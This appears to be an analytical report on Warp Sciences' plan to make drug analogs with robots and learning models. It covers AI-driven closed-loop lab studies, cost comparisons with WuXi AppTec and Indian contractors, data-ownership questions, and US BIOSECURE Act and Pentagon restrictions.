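The simplest useful prediction is whether a reaction will work. It is harder to predict the yield, or to choose the catalyst, solvent and temperature that will give the best one. Other models predict properties of the finished compound, such as how well it dissolves. *An overview of reaction outcome prediction with physics-based and data-driven methods* (Joung, Casetti and colleagues, 2026) covers both models that calculate how molecules should react and models that learn from past reactions, which is the approach Warp's plan relies on.

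If better predictions raised the success rate of each reaction in the earlier three-step example from 80% to 90%, Warp would run 3.7 reactions per finished compound instead of 4.8, a reduction of more than a fifth.

This helps the customer only if the model finds better conditions for difficult reactions. A model could also raise the success rate by screening out difficult analogs, and then the customer would get even fewer of the unusual polar compounds that are often missing already.

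### What to record, and why failures matter

A good record contains enough detail for another chemist to repeat the reaction. It lists the exact structures and amounts of the ingredients, the catalyst, the solvent, the temperature, the time and the order of addition. It also lists the yield and the by-products. "Failed" is a poor label for training because it could mean that nothing reacted or that the product formed but was lost during purification.

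Chemists rarely publish failed reactions, so a model trained on journals has few failures to learn from. If 95 of every 100 reactions in its training data worked, the model could be right about that data 95% of the time by always predicting success. About a third of Suzuki attempts at AbbVie failed, so always predicting success would be wrong about a third of the time there.

A large collection of reactions can also leave out whole areas of chemistry. MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions* describes a model trained on more than a million reactions from patents. Those patents left out certain metals and kinds of catalytic reaction, and Connor Coley, one of the developers, acknowledges that this limits the model.

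Drug companies record their failures, but *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (Neves, Hao and Aikonen, 2025) describes company notebooks as inconsistent and noisy. Janssen's notebooks hold far more reactions than Warp will run for years, but Warp could learn more from each one by logging every reaction in the same way.

### The Maria Lab experiment

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two closed loops, one in chemistry and one in protein production, in which a model used each round of results to choose the next experiments.

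The chemistry study connected OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's AI system for planning and analyzing experiments, and to the automated laboratory that Maria directs. The study ran from 4 March to 4 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026). GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and chemists picked four to test.

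In one proposal, GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to the Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join a nitrogen atom in one molecule to a carbon atom in a boronic acid. The reaction gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, nitrogen compounds that are common in drug research, partly because the boronic acid breaks down before it can react.

In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues paired 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids, giving 96 combinations. They based their starting conditions on the 3,904 reactions that Gandhi, Brown and colleagues ran for *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* (2025).

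In the first round, the laboratory compared ten oxidants by running all 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions, for a total of 5,088 reactions. With the same amount of copper, TEMPO raised the mean yield from 12.2% to 19.6%. Most of the other oxidants made little difference or lowered the yield. GPT-5.4 analyzed the data and proposed a second round of 4,992 reactions, mainly to find the best amounts of TEMPO and copper. The best combination had a mean yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without TEMPO. The number of pairs with a yield above 30% rose from 15 to 36.

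The increase from 16.6% to 25.2% is between conditions within the second round, so it measures the effect of TEMPO and the adjusted recipe. The rise from 19.6% to 25.2% between rounds better indicates what the model gained from the first results, but this comparison is rough because the laboratory had run out of three of the 20 ingredients and replaced them.

Measuring by-products helped explain the result. At the chosen copper level, TEMPO reduced the average yield of the main side reaction, which destroys the boronic acid, from 37.3% to 30.2%.

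Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand on a larger scale, and yields improved for 11 of them, in one case from 36% to 99%. The chemists had chosen four of the pairs partly because they did well with TEMPO in the first round, so those four are weaker evidence. Eight of the other ten improved, which is more convincing, and nine of those ten used boronic acids that were new to the study.

GPT-5.4 had not predicted that TEMPO would raise yields much. sjastrzebski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model treated the compound mainly as a way to study how the reaction works. He thinks the model would probably have dropped the idea if it could have run only a few experiments. Being able to run many experiments therefore seems to have mattered more than good prediction. Two of the other three proposals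 also held up in the laboratory. Molecule.one's later project with Gemini 4 took about a third as long.

### The Ginkgo experiment

Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 involved more experiments but a simpler task, which was to find the cheapest recipe for making a fluorescent protein with an extract of broken-open bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* a cost of $422 per gram, down from $698 for the best published recipe. The new recipe also made 27% more protein per liter.

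GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, and Ginkgo's robots made four copies of every mixture. Software rejected designs the robots could not carry out. The brightness of each mixture showed how much protein it contained, and GPT-5 used the readings to design the next plates. It designed 29,527 of the project's 36,000 mixtures over six rounds.

The lowest cost per gram fell in every round, but only partly because GPT-5 had more results to work from. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. They also began sending it a fuller record of each experiment, including control readings, chemical batch numbers, dispensing errors and each plate's actual incubation time. Ginkgo's staff had meanwhile improved the DNA and the cell extract. Performance then jumped, but the experiment does not show how much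 each change contributed.

GPT-5 also made some mistakes that no trained biologist would. When it got access to new ingredients, it added so many that one design called for a negative amount of water, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Technicians noticed the error and ran the experiment with a slightly larger volume. Smith and colleagues found such basic design flaws in only two of 480 plates.

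### What people did, and what the models learned

People did important work in both experiments:

| Job | Maria Lab | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Chemists suggested directions and picked four of the model's proposals | Researchers set the goal of a lower cost per gram |
| Designing experiments | The AI systems did it, with small corrections from chemists | GPT-5 did it, within limits that researchers wrote into the software |
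| Programming the machines | Maria turned the plans into laboratory instructions | Ginkgo's staff wrote the machine instructions |
| Handling materials | People helped prepare reagents and supplies | Staff prepared, loaded and unloaded them |
| Fixing problems | Chemists ruled out a solvent that might react with some oxidants | Staff changed stock solutions that dispensed badly or formed solids |
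| Checking the result | Chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand | Staff tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes |

The two experiments are good evidence that a general AI model with a fast laboratory can improve a process within months, but much weaker evidence for Warp's cycle, because neither account reports that OpenAI retrained its model on the results. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 received the data as input to reason about. Smith and colleagues say their laboratory could produce enough data for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, but they do not report doing any.

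Both loops also aimed to improve a single number and could repeat nearly the same procedure thousands of times. A Warp customer, by contrast, may want 100 different compounds, each made once, and then have to wait for results from several assays. In the earlier example, an order of 100 analogs takes 244 reactions, so Warp would need about 41 such orders to match the 10,080 reactions in the Chan–Lam study.

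Molecule.one had run 300,000 reactions by October 2025, according to its *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). It was then running 12,000 a week with simple robots and tiny volumes. Warp would need more than 1,200 orders to reach 300,000 reactions. If Warp wants data on that scale, it will have to pay for a separate screening laboratory, because its customers' orders will not supply enough.

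### Whether learning carries over between customers

Nexithon Technologies points out that every customer's molecules are different, so a model trained on one program may not help with the next. The best evidence on whether it will comes from tests on ingredients absent from the model's training data.

Molecule.one asked three PhD chemists to predict which of 100 Suzuki couplings would give a yield above 10%. It gave its own model the same task, after removing from the training data every reaction that used any of the tested building blocks. Of the half that the model rated most promising, 87.1% succeeded, compared with 60% for the chemists. The gap is too large to be chance, though the company designed and ran the test itself.

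Newer studies of other reactions also suggest that more and better data helps:

- Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards global reaction feasibility and robustness prediction with high throughput data*, ran 11,669 amide couplings in 156 working hours. Their model predicted whether a coupling would work with 89.48% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many of the couplings worked, since always predicting success would score 80% if 80% of them did.
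- Neves, Hao and Aikonen combined published data on the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which uses palladium to join carbon to nitrogen, with new experiments. The resulting models made much better predictions for unfamiliar molecules and conditions than earlier ones had, and laboratory tests confirmed some of their recommendations.

In October 2026, Molecule.one said Maria predicted reaction outcomes up to three times as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the comparison is fair, it supports Weil's view that even the strongest general models lack chemistry data.

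Zhong and colleagues also found that choosing the most informative experiments cut the data they needed by 80%, which would reduce their 11,669 reactions to about 2,300. Warp could not cut the data it needs by nearly as much on paid orders, because its customers choose the molecules.

How much one customer's data helps the others depends on what the model predicts. An amide coupling works much the same way whether it is used to make a cancer drug or an antibiotic, so a model of that reaction should help most customers. Measurements of solubility and breakdown by liver enzymes should also be useful across projects, since every customer needs them. Data on how strongly a compound blocks one protein mostly helps other companies working on the same protein, which are the customer's direct competitors.

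An optimized recipe may not work even for a similar task. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared in clearly visible amounts, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the savings still have to be shown for other proteins.

### Who owns the results

Contracts for this kind of work usually give the client the compounds, the results and any inventions based on them. The contractor normally keeps its general methods and know-how, and may use the client's confidential information only to do the job. Under such terms, if Warp found a better way to run a Suzuki coupling, it could keep using it. Training a model for other customers on the client's structures and results would probably breach the contract unless the client had agreed. Warp does not appear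 to have published its terms.

Clients have good reasons to refuse. They often have not yet applied for patents on their analogs, and an early disclosure could cost them the patent. A trained model can memorize parts of its training data, although it does not normally contain a readable list of compounds, and an unusually confident prediction may reveal that a compound was in that data. Clients who leave Chinese contractors because they worry about their data are likely to ask what Warp does with it.

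Warp can still learn a good deal without keeping any structures. If it tries two coupling agents on 64 amides for one client, and one agent makes 58 of them while the other makes 45, it can start with the better agent on the next client's order without revealing the first client's molecules. Conditions can also be useful to another laboratory. In the Chan–Lam study, Rzymkowski and colleagues began with conditions inspired by Gandhi and colleagues' results. Molecule.one similarly published its procedures and tables of conditions, but its chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) that it has no plans to release the raw reaction data.

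Removing the structures also removes the explanation for many failures. In the Chan–Lam study, two boronic acids with basic nitrogen groups gave low yields, possibly because the nitrogen binds to the copper. A table of conditions would include the yields but not the nitrogen groups. Warp could ask clients to let it record the building block, which anyone can buy from a catalog, and the few atoms around the new bond. That would preserve much of the chemical information while hiding most of the client's molecule.

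Warp Sciences could offer a discount to clients that allow training on their data. Another option is federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own computers and passes on only the changes to the model. Ten drug companies tried this in a European project called MELLODDY, which ended in 2022, and reported modest improvements in predicting what compounds do.

The cleanest solution is for Warp to run its own reactions on molecules that nobody else owns. Molecule.one says it used models trained only on its own data to make a library of compounds for a biotechnology company, with a 90% success rate. It does not name the client or say how many compounds it attempted. But if that rate is typical, a contractor can help its customers without training on their results. Warp would have to pay for the experiments itself, though, which would weaken the idea that customers'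 orders fund its data.

### Whether noisy data spoils the gain

Nexithon Technologies warns that a model trained on sloppy experiments learns inaccurate chemistry. The damage depends on whether the errors are random, because random errors average out over enough experiments. Even so, it is usually cheaper to reduce them at the source. In Ginkgo's first round, the protein readings from copies of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%. To improve dispensing, staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that formed solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Averaging four copies at 17% variation is as reliable as averaging 22 copies at 40%.

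Errors that always point in the same direction do not average out. Ginkgo's cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in small tubes but only 0.66 in 96-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the liquid. Another mixture made 2.75 grams in tubes and 2.00 in plates. A model trained only on the plate results would rank the second mixture higher, even though the first makes more protein in tubes.

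Warp would face a similar problem if it used models trained on tiny test reactions to plan larger ones. Byrski says yields in microliter reactions tend to read lower than in larger ones. This does little harm if all the yields are low by about the same amount, since the best conditions still rank highest, but it is more serious if only some are low. Warp should repeat a sample of its small reactions at full size, including some that seemed to fail, and give the models both results.

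### Testing the cycle on new orders

Warp could keep two versions of its models to test whether data from customers' orders improves them. It would train one version on all the data it is allowed to use and the other only on data from before its first customer. For each reaction in a new order, it would pick one version at random to choose the conditions. If both versions did equally well, the customers' data would not have improved the models.

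Two orders of 100 analogs would provide enough reactions to detect a large improvement. With about 200 reactions per version, Warp would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90%. Detecting a rise to 85% would take about 900 reactions per version, or seven to eight orders. The customers would have to fix the list of analogs before the test began, so that leaving out difficult ones could not raise either version's score.

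## Matching the price and speed of Chinese contractors

Stanciuc reports that drug companies have long hired Chinese contractors to make compounds because they charge less and work faster. Warp has to compete on price and speed from the San Francisco area, where chemists are expensive. It does not appear to have published any prices.

### How the work moved to China

In the 1990s, large drug companies still made most of their analogs in their own laboratories. Ge Li, a chemist who had trained and worked in the United States, co-founded WuXi AppTec in 2000 to do some of that work in China. Western companies first sent out routine jobs, such as making more of an intermediate they already had a recipe for. As the contractors proved reliable, customers gave them whole sets of analogs to make, and later to test.

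Large and small companies outsource for different reasons, according to WuXi AppTec's *Announcement of the Unaudited Interim Results*. Large ones want to cut research costs because their returns are low and their best-selling drugs are losing patent protection. Small ones don't have the time or money to build laboratories. Warp's price matters most to large companies, while small ones may care more about how soon they get their compounds.

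Customers can buy a chemist's time by the year at a fixed rate. They choose what the chemist works on and can change the plan after each result, but they pay even if a synthesis fails. Customers can also pay per compound, in which case the contractor takes the risk of failure and charges more for difficult molecules. A robotic laboratory employs few chemists, so Warp will probably charge per compound. Customers who are used to redirecting a team partway through the week may miss being able to do so.

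In 2024 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a US industry group, surveyed 124 biotechnology companies and found that 74% had contracts with Chinese providers of preclinical and clinical services, according to a Reuters report cited by Nexithon Technologies. The figure covers far more than making analogs, since it would include a company that used a Chinese contractor only for a human trial. It shows that most of Warp's likely customers know how to work with a contractor in China, but the survey didn't measure how much each company spent or how many would pay to leave their contractor.

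### WuXi AppTec's chemistry business

WuXi AppTec is the contractor Warp will most often have to beat. It has nearly 6,000 active customers and partners in more than 30 countries, according to AAP's *WuXi AppTec Receives Frost & Sullivan's 2025 Global Company of the Year*. In 2025 its chemistry business took in 36.47 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) and delivered more than 420,000 new compounds, according to WuXi AppTec's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. US customers supplied 72% of the whole company's revenue, excluding businesses it was selling or closing. Their spending rose 34.3% that year despite political pressure to leave.

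Most of the money comes from later stages than the one Warp has chosen. WuXi publishes separate figures for developing and manufacturing drugs and for peptides and oligonucleotides, which are short strands of DNA or RNA. Subtracting those from the chemistry total leaves a remainder that is presumably mostly discovery chemistry, including analogs. The figures for 2026 come from 张, in *药明康德前三季度收入同比增长38.6%，再度上调全年收入指引至610-619亿元*:

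| Part of WuXi's chemistry business | 2025 revenue | January–September 2026 | Growth in yuan on the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and manufacturing small-molecule drugs | $2.8 billion | $3.5 billion | 66% |
| Peptides and oligonucleotides | $1.6 billion | $1.7 billion | 47% |
| The remainder, presumably mostly discovery chemistry | $0.72 billion | $0.63 billion | About 9% |

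The dollar amounts for 2025 use a rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by Yicai Global's *WuXi AppTec Jumps After First-Half Earnings Beat*. Those for 2026 use about 6.8, from Yicai's *China's WuXi AppTec Hits Limit Up as First-Half Profit Soars 29%* (2026).

Dividing the 2025 remainder by 420,000 compounds gives about 12,300 yuan each, or roughly $1,700. This average is a useful guide to the prices Warp must compete with. It may not be what any customer pays, because it mixes simple amides with long syntheses and the remainder may include other work.

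WuXi's early-stage work is growing slowly but getting more profitable. The company attributes a 137% rise in its third-quarter profit partly to higher volumes and prices in this work, according to 每日经济新闻's *药明康德：第三季度净利润同比增长137%* (2026). Higher prices make WuXi easier for Warp to undercut. The yuan's rise of about 6% against the dollar may push WuXi's prices up further, because it earns much of its revenue in dollars but pays most of its chemists in yuan.

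### Why the Chinese contractors are fast

Low wages explain the price better than the speed. They let a contractor employ a very large team and put many people on one order, but they don't make each reaction finish sooner.

If one chemist delivers 50 finished analogs a year, allowing for several steps per compound and for failures, the 51 compounds that survive from the earlier order of 100 designs would take one chemist about a year, or twelve chemists about a month. At the same rate, WuXi would need about 9,000 chemists to make the 450,000 compounds it delivered in the 12 months to September 2026, so moving twelve of them to an urgent order would hardly affect its other work. Warp has about 20 employees, not all of them chemists. Until its robots can do much of the work, one order of this size could take up the laboratory's full capacity.

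Contractors in China also have many sellers of building blocks nearby, including two of the larger ones, Bide Pharmatech in Shanghai and PharmaBlock in Nanjing. A chemist in Shanghai who finds that an amine is impure may be able to get another bottle in a day or two, while a chemist in California may have to wait for an international shipment to arrive and clear customs. These delays can matter more than robot speed, as they did for Onepot's first order, so keeping more chemicals in stock might save Warp more time than faster machines would.

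Warp does have one advantage in speed. A customer in South San Francisco could receive its compounds the same afternoon, while a shipment from China might take five days, or about 15% of the 33-day cycle described earlier. The advantage disappears if the customer also has WuXi test the compounds, because they then never leave China.

### What a finished compound costs

The cost of a delivered compound is the yearly cost of the people or machines divided by the number of compounds they deliver in that year. Compounds that fail add to the cost but not to the number delivered.

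The yearly rates below are assumptions, not price quotes. They cover pay, laboratory space, ordinary materials and the contractor's profit. Another assumption is that every chemist delivers 50 compounds a year, despite differences in skill and equipment.

The imagined robotic laboratory has $6 million of equipment that lasts five years, or $1.2 million a year. Its 12 employees cost $250,000 each, or $3 million a year, and rent, repairs and computing cost $800,000. Its fixed costs are therefore $5 million a year. Materials cost $60 per reaction. At the assumed 80% success rate per step, the three-step syntheses in the earlier example need 4.8 reactions for every compound delivered, so materials add about $290 per compound. The figures for equipment, staff, overhead and materials per reaction are also assumptions.

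| Who makes the compounds | Yearly cost | Compounds delivered per year | Cost per compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chemist in India | $65,000 | 50 | $1,300 |
| One chemist in China | $80,000 | 50 | $1,600 |
| One chemist at a US contractor | $250,000 | 50 | $5,000 |
| Robotic laboratory in the US | $5.3 million | 1,000 | $5,290 |
| Same laboratory | $5.6 million | 2,000 | $2,790 |
| Same laboratory | $6.1 million | 3,800 | $1,610 |
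| Same laboratory | $7.9 million | 10,000 | $790 |

The Chinese cost of $1,600 is close to the $1,700 estimated from WuXi's accounts, so the assumptions behind it are at least plausible together.

The robots match the Chinese price when the fixed cost per compound equals that price minus the cost of materials. That takes 5,000,000 ÷ (1,600 − 290), or about 3,820 compounds a year, which is roughly the output from 75 orders of 100 designs. Beating a US contractor that works by hand takes only about 1,060 compounds a year. Warp could therefore be a big improvement on other American laboratories and still cost more than WuXi.

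Onepot makes tens of compounds a day, but most of them need only one reaction. Suppose its machines run 40 reactions a day and deliver 30 compounds. At 4.8 reactions per three-step analog, the same machines would deliver about eight analogs a day, or about 2,100 in 250 working days. In the imagined laboratory, those analogs would cost about $2,700 each.

Robots do not easily beat chemists on simple compounds either, because chemists also make these faster than complex ones. If a Chinese chemist can deliver 200 one-step amides a year, each costs $400. A robotic laboratory that spends $80 on materials for each amide would have to deliver more than 15,000 a year to match that price. Warp's best market may be compounds that need a few steps but use reactions its machines run well.

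Labor is the largest cost even in the robotic laboratory. Doubling the price of the equipment would raise the break-even output to about 4,700 compounds, while halving the staff would lower it to about 2,700. At the original break-even point, the 12 employees together can spend about six hours on each compound. A US chemist who makes 50 compounds in a 2,000-hour year spends 40 hours on each. The robots must therefore remove about five sixths of the human work before Warp can match the Chinese price.

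O'Shei warns that human intervention quickly reduces the margin. In the example, each extra hour of help costs $125. One extra hour per compound raises the break-even output to about 4,200 compounds a year, and five extra hours raise it to about 7,300.

The example also leaves out the cost of developing the robots and models. If Warp spent $20 million a year on that, it would add more than $5,000 to the cost of each compound if Warp made 3,820 a year, or $400 if it made 50,000. Warp's investors can pay for research for several years, so it could charge less than its full cost at first, and low early prices would be weak evidence that the robots save money.

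Warp may not have to match the Chinese price. If customers would pay a quarter more to keep the work in the United States, the target would be $2,000 per compound and the break-even output about 2,900 compounds. Faster delivery could justify a larger premium. For a small company that spends $1 million a month, each week costs about $230,000, nearly three times the $82,000 that 51 compounds would cost in China. If those compounds are the only thing holding up its program, getting them a week earlier would be worth paying double.

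### Chinese robots and Indian chemists

Chinese contractors can also buy robots. WuXi AppTec already has an automated workflow that runs day and night to measure drugs in biological samples, a task that is easier to automate than synthesis. The company plans to invest 8.0 to 8.5 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2026, according to 张. That is more than five times Warp's funding round, although much of it is for manufacturing plants.

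If a laboratory in China had the same robots and 12 employees at $80,000 each, its fixed costs would fall from $5 million to about $3 million a year. At 10,000 compounds a year, each would cost about $590, compared with $790 in the United States. The American compounds would cost about a third more, whereas compounds made by hand cost three times as much in the United States as in China. So even if WuXi had equally good robots, the price gap would be small enough that customers could choose a supplier based on speed, secrecy or politics. WuXi would also save less by automating, because its labor is cheaper.

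WuXi could respond sooner by cutting prices. A 20% cut across the discovery remainder would have cost it about 1 billion yuan in 2025, less than 5% of its gross profit. The same cut would raise Warp's break-even output from 3,820 compounds to about 5,050. WuXi also has good reason to keep early work cheap. WuXi AppTec reports that 310 molecules moved from its discovery service into development in 2025, and the company can earn more money by testing and manufacturing them. Warp has no factory, so it can't earn manufacturing income from a molecule later. WuXi's recent price rises suggest that it does not yet see a need to cut prices.

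Warp's AI background may not set it apart from WuXi for long, either. WuXi's biology unit already does laboratory work for companies that use AI to discover drugs, according to 中财网's *药明康德Q3业绩超预期 AI订单加速兑现* (2026). Those companies are natural customers for Warp.

Indian contractors such as Syngene, Aragen and Sai Life Sciences may be more serious competitors to Warp than Chinese ones. They also make and test analogs, and US restrictions on Chinese contractors could send them more work. A company that has already decided to leave China will compare Warp with them, not with WuXi. Warp would have to deliver about 4,950 compounds a year from one laboratory to match the assumed Indian cost of $1,300 per compound, nearly a third more than it needs to match the Chinese price. The Indian companies can also start with trained chemists, while Warp still has to train its robots.

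A customer could compare Warp with an Indian contractor by sending both the same 30 designs, including some difficult ones, and paying only for the compounds that arrive. It could then divide each contractor's whole bill, including shipping, by the number of compounds that pass the customer's own purity check. At the assumed costs, 30 compounds from India would cost $39,000, which is little compared with the cost of using the wrong contractor for a year.

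### Chinese building blocks in American compounds

Warp could still depend on Chinese suppliers even if it carries out the last few steps of synthesis in California. Many of the building blocks sold in the United States come from China, often through a distributor with an American address on its label. Warp could buy from other countries, but not always as cheaply or quickly. Enamine, the largest alternative for many unusual building blocks, has its main laboratories in Kyiv, where the war makes supply less certain.

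A higher price for Chinese building blocks would do Warp little harm. If they cost $100 per delivered compound and a tariff added 50%, the break-even output would rise only from 3,820 to about 3,970. Losing access to them would be much worse, because a synthesis cannot start if even one ingredient is missing.

Warp could protect itself by keeping a large stock of building blocks. Ten thousand of them at an assumed $100 each would cost $1 million, less than 0.5% of what it has raised. The stock would also shorten the time most orders take. But chemists keep asking for new building blocks, and popular ones run out, so Warp would still depend on China, though the stock would give it some months to find other suppliers. Warp could also make some building blocks itself, but this would take robot time away from making analogs.

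Customers who want to avoid delays from a trade dispute should ask Warp where its ingredients come from. The source matters less to customers who mainly want to keep their structures secret, because a supplier that sells Warp one common amine learns almost nothing about the finished molecule, especially if Warp buys the amine for stock.

### What the valuation implies

Warp would need roughly $145 million in annual revenue to justify its $865 million valuation if investors valued it at the same multiple of sales as WuXi. In June 2026, WuXi paid 2.5 billion Hong Kong dollars for 20.1 million of its own shares, or about HK$124 each. At that price, all 2.98 billion of its shares were worth about $47 billion, roughly six times its revenue of about $7.9 billion over the 12 months to June.

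At the same multiple, Warp would need $144 million a year in revenue to be worth $865 million. Leaving out the $215 million of new cash reduces the figure to about $108 million. According to 中财网, WuXi's shares trade at 17 times yearly earnings. At that ratio, Warp would need to earn $51 million a year to be worth $865 million, which would take about $127 million in revenue if it were as profitable as WuXi.

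Six times sales is a generous valuation for a contractor, and WuXi's is supported by unusually high profits and a large manufacturing business. If Warp were valued like an ordinary chemistry laboratory, at twice its sales, it would need about $430 million in revenue for its investors to break even. The same revenue would triple their money if Warp were valued at six times sales.

To reach even $144 million in annual sales at $1,700 per compound, Warp would have to sell about 85,000 compounds a year, nearly a fifth of WuXi's recent output. If US customers account for the same share of WuXi's discovery chemistry revenue as of its total revenue, they spent about $520 million on discovery chemistry there in 2025. Warp's sales would have to equal more than a quarter of that.

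Warp can probably afford the machines. Nine of the imagined laboratories, each able to deliver 10,000 compounds a year, would contain $54 million of equipment and employ 108 people. At a price of $1,700 and a cost of $790 per compound, their gross margin would be about 54%, nearly the same as WuXi's in the first half of 2026. Finding enough work would be harder, because selling 85,000 compounds a year would take more than 1,600 orders the size of the one in the earlier example.

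## Following US restrictions on Chinese contractors

Some drug companies may pay Warp more than they pay WuXi AppTec because they think US law will soon force them to stop using WuXi. As of early December 2026, the law did not require this. Congress had passed the BIOSECURE Act a year earlier to keep federal money away from certain foreign biotechnology companies, but the government appears not to have named any of them yet, and the bans will probably not start before 2028. The Pentagon put WuXi on a separate blacklist in June but took it off in November because of a court order.

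### Whom the BIOSECURE Act binds

The Act became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". Agencies also may not sign, extend or renew a contract with a company that would use such equipment or services to carry out that contract. Similar bans cover federal loans and grants.

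Suppose a company has a federal grant for an antibiotic and private money for a cancer drug. If the government named WuXi, the company could not spend the grant on WuXi's services, but it could still use its investors' money to pay WuXi for the cancer work. It would need records that separate the two projects. A company with no federal contracts, grants or loans could keep using WuXi for everything.

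Medicare and Medicaid payments do not count as federal contracts under the Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. A drug company would therefore not lose those sales for having used WuXi to make its early analogs. Companies that sell medicines directly to agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs need to be more careful, especially if a listed contractor manufactures an ingredient.

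The Act may not cover making analogs, because it defines a biotechnology service as one "related to biological materials". Joining an acid to an amine involves no biological material, whereas testing the product on a protein or on liver enzymes does. If WuXi became a company of concern because of its biology work, a customer that bought only chemistry from it could argue that the ban did not apply. But the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can widen the definition, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update* warns that the Act has no exemption for research or preclinical work. A company with federal money should not rely on this argument until OMB publishes its guidance.

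### How the government names companies

OMB chooses the companies of concern from suggestions by the Secretary of Defense. It can name a company that does any biotechnology work and is on the 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of companies it says are linked to China's military.

OMB can also name a company that is not on that list, but only if it finds that a foreign adversary's government directs or controls the company, or that the company works for that government, and that the company threatens national security. The threat must involve ties to the adversary's military or intelligence agencies, or the misuse of people's genetic and similar biological data. OMB must notify the company, give it 90 days to respond, and keep its name private until making a final decision.

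The first list is due by 18 December 2026, and OMB appears not to have published it by early December. A company that OMB notified after 19 September could still be within its 90 days on the due date, so it could be missing from the first list and still be added later.

The companies most likely to be on the first list are those already on the 1260H list. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026) identifies BGI, MGI Tech, Novogene and Origincell, which are mostly known for genetic sequencing or cell storage. The first list may therefore include no company that makes analogs.

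Several more steps have to follow before the bans apply:

| Step | Latest date if each step takes its full time |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | June 2027 |
| The government changes its purchasing rules | June 2028 |
| The bans start for companies on the 1260H list | August 2028 |
| The bans start for other companies that OMB names | September 2028 |
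| Protection for existing contracts ends | June 2033 |

Agencies could move faster, but if one of them misses a deadline, the later dates slip too.

The five-year protection covers contracts signed before the bans start, including options already negotiated. A company could sign a long contract with WuXi in 2027 and use it for years to carry out federal contracts. But the protection lifts only the bans on dealing with companies that use a listed contractor, not the separate ban on spending grant or loan money directly on that contractor's services. A small company that pays for its analogs from a grant may therefore get no grace period.

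Greenberg Traurig and Latham & Watkins' *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law Limiting Grants With Biotechnology Companies of Concern* say the protection excludes contracts with companies that were on the 1260H list when the Act became law, but the paragraph that creates the protection contains no such exclusion. The difference matters to customers of BGI and MGI but not to WuXi's, because the Pentagon had not yet listed WuXi.

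An agency can waive the bans in a particular case if OMB approves. A waiver lasts up to a year and can be extended once by 180 days, which is too short for most drug programs.

### The Pentagon's case against WuXi AppTec

The Pentagon listed WuXi on 8 June 2026. Its one-sentence justification was that the Chinese agency in charge of state-owned companies indirectly owned WuXi, and that WuXi had indirect ties to China's defense science agency and army. WuXi sued three days later. On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

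The ownership claim arose because the Pentagon mistakenly believed that a fund linked to AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32% of WuXi. The fund had actually put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares in 2019. WuXi calculated that those shares were worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company. A 5.32% stake in WuXi would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times everything the fund owned.

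To link WuXi to the defense science agency, the Pentagon relied on Chinese government approvals for drug studies at hospitals affiliated with five universities that the agency supervises. The Pentagon said WuXi had received the approvals and run the studies with the universities. But the records listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory, and most of the applicants were global drug companies. Boasberg pointed out that the University of Michigan had applied for one study at a hospital affiliated with one of the same universities, so the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

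The claim about the army was based on a single study at a military hospital. The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had applied for the approval, and a WuXi subsidiary was again one of the outside laboratories.

WuXi denies any military or state control. In a letter to customers quoted in Fierce Pharma's *WuXi AppTec lands on Pentagon blacklist, facing Biosecure ban*, it said none of its executives or directors had a military or political party affiliation. It had earlier told the Pentagon that it had never received funding from the Communist Party or the army.

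Boasberg ruled only that WuXi was likely to win, and the Pentagon can list WuXi again if it describes its evidence accurately and explains why that evidence meets the legal test. The ruling strongly suggests that the Pentagon's case was careless. It is weaker evidence that WuXi has no troubling ties, though the Pentagon did not claim to have classified evidence and had every reason to use its best material.

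The government asked Boasberg to suspend his order during any appeal, and he refused. The Pentagon would not say whether it would appeal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), and no appeal appears to have been made public. In November the Pentagon formally removed WuXi from the list but reserved the right to put it back.

WuXi's removal from the 1260H list prevents OMB from naming the company on that basis. OMB could still name it by the other route, because the court order does not bind OMB. That route requires evidence of both a security threat and state direction or control, and the material that failed in court would be weak evidence of either.

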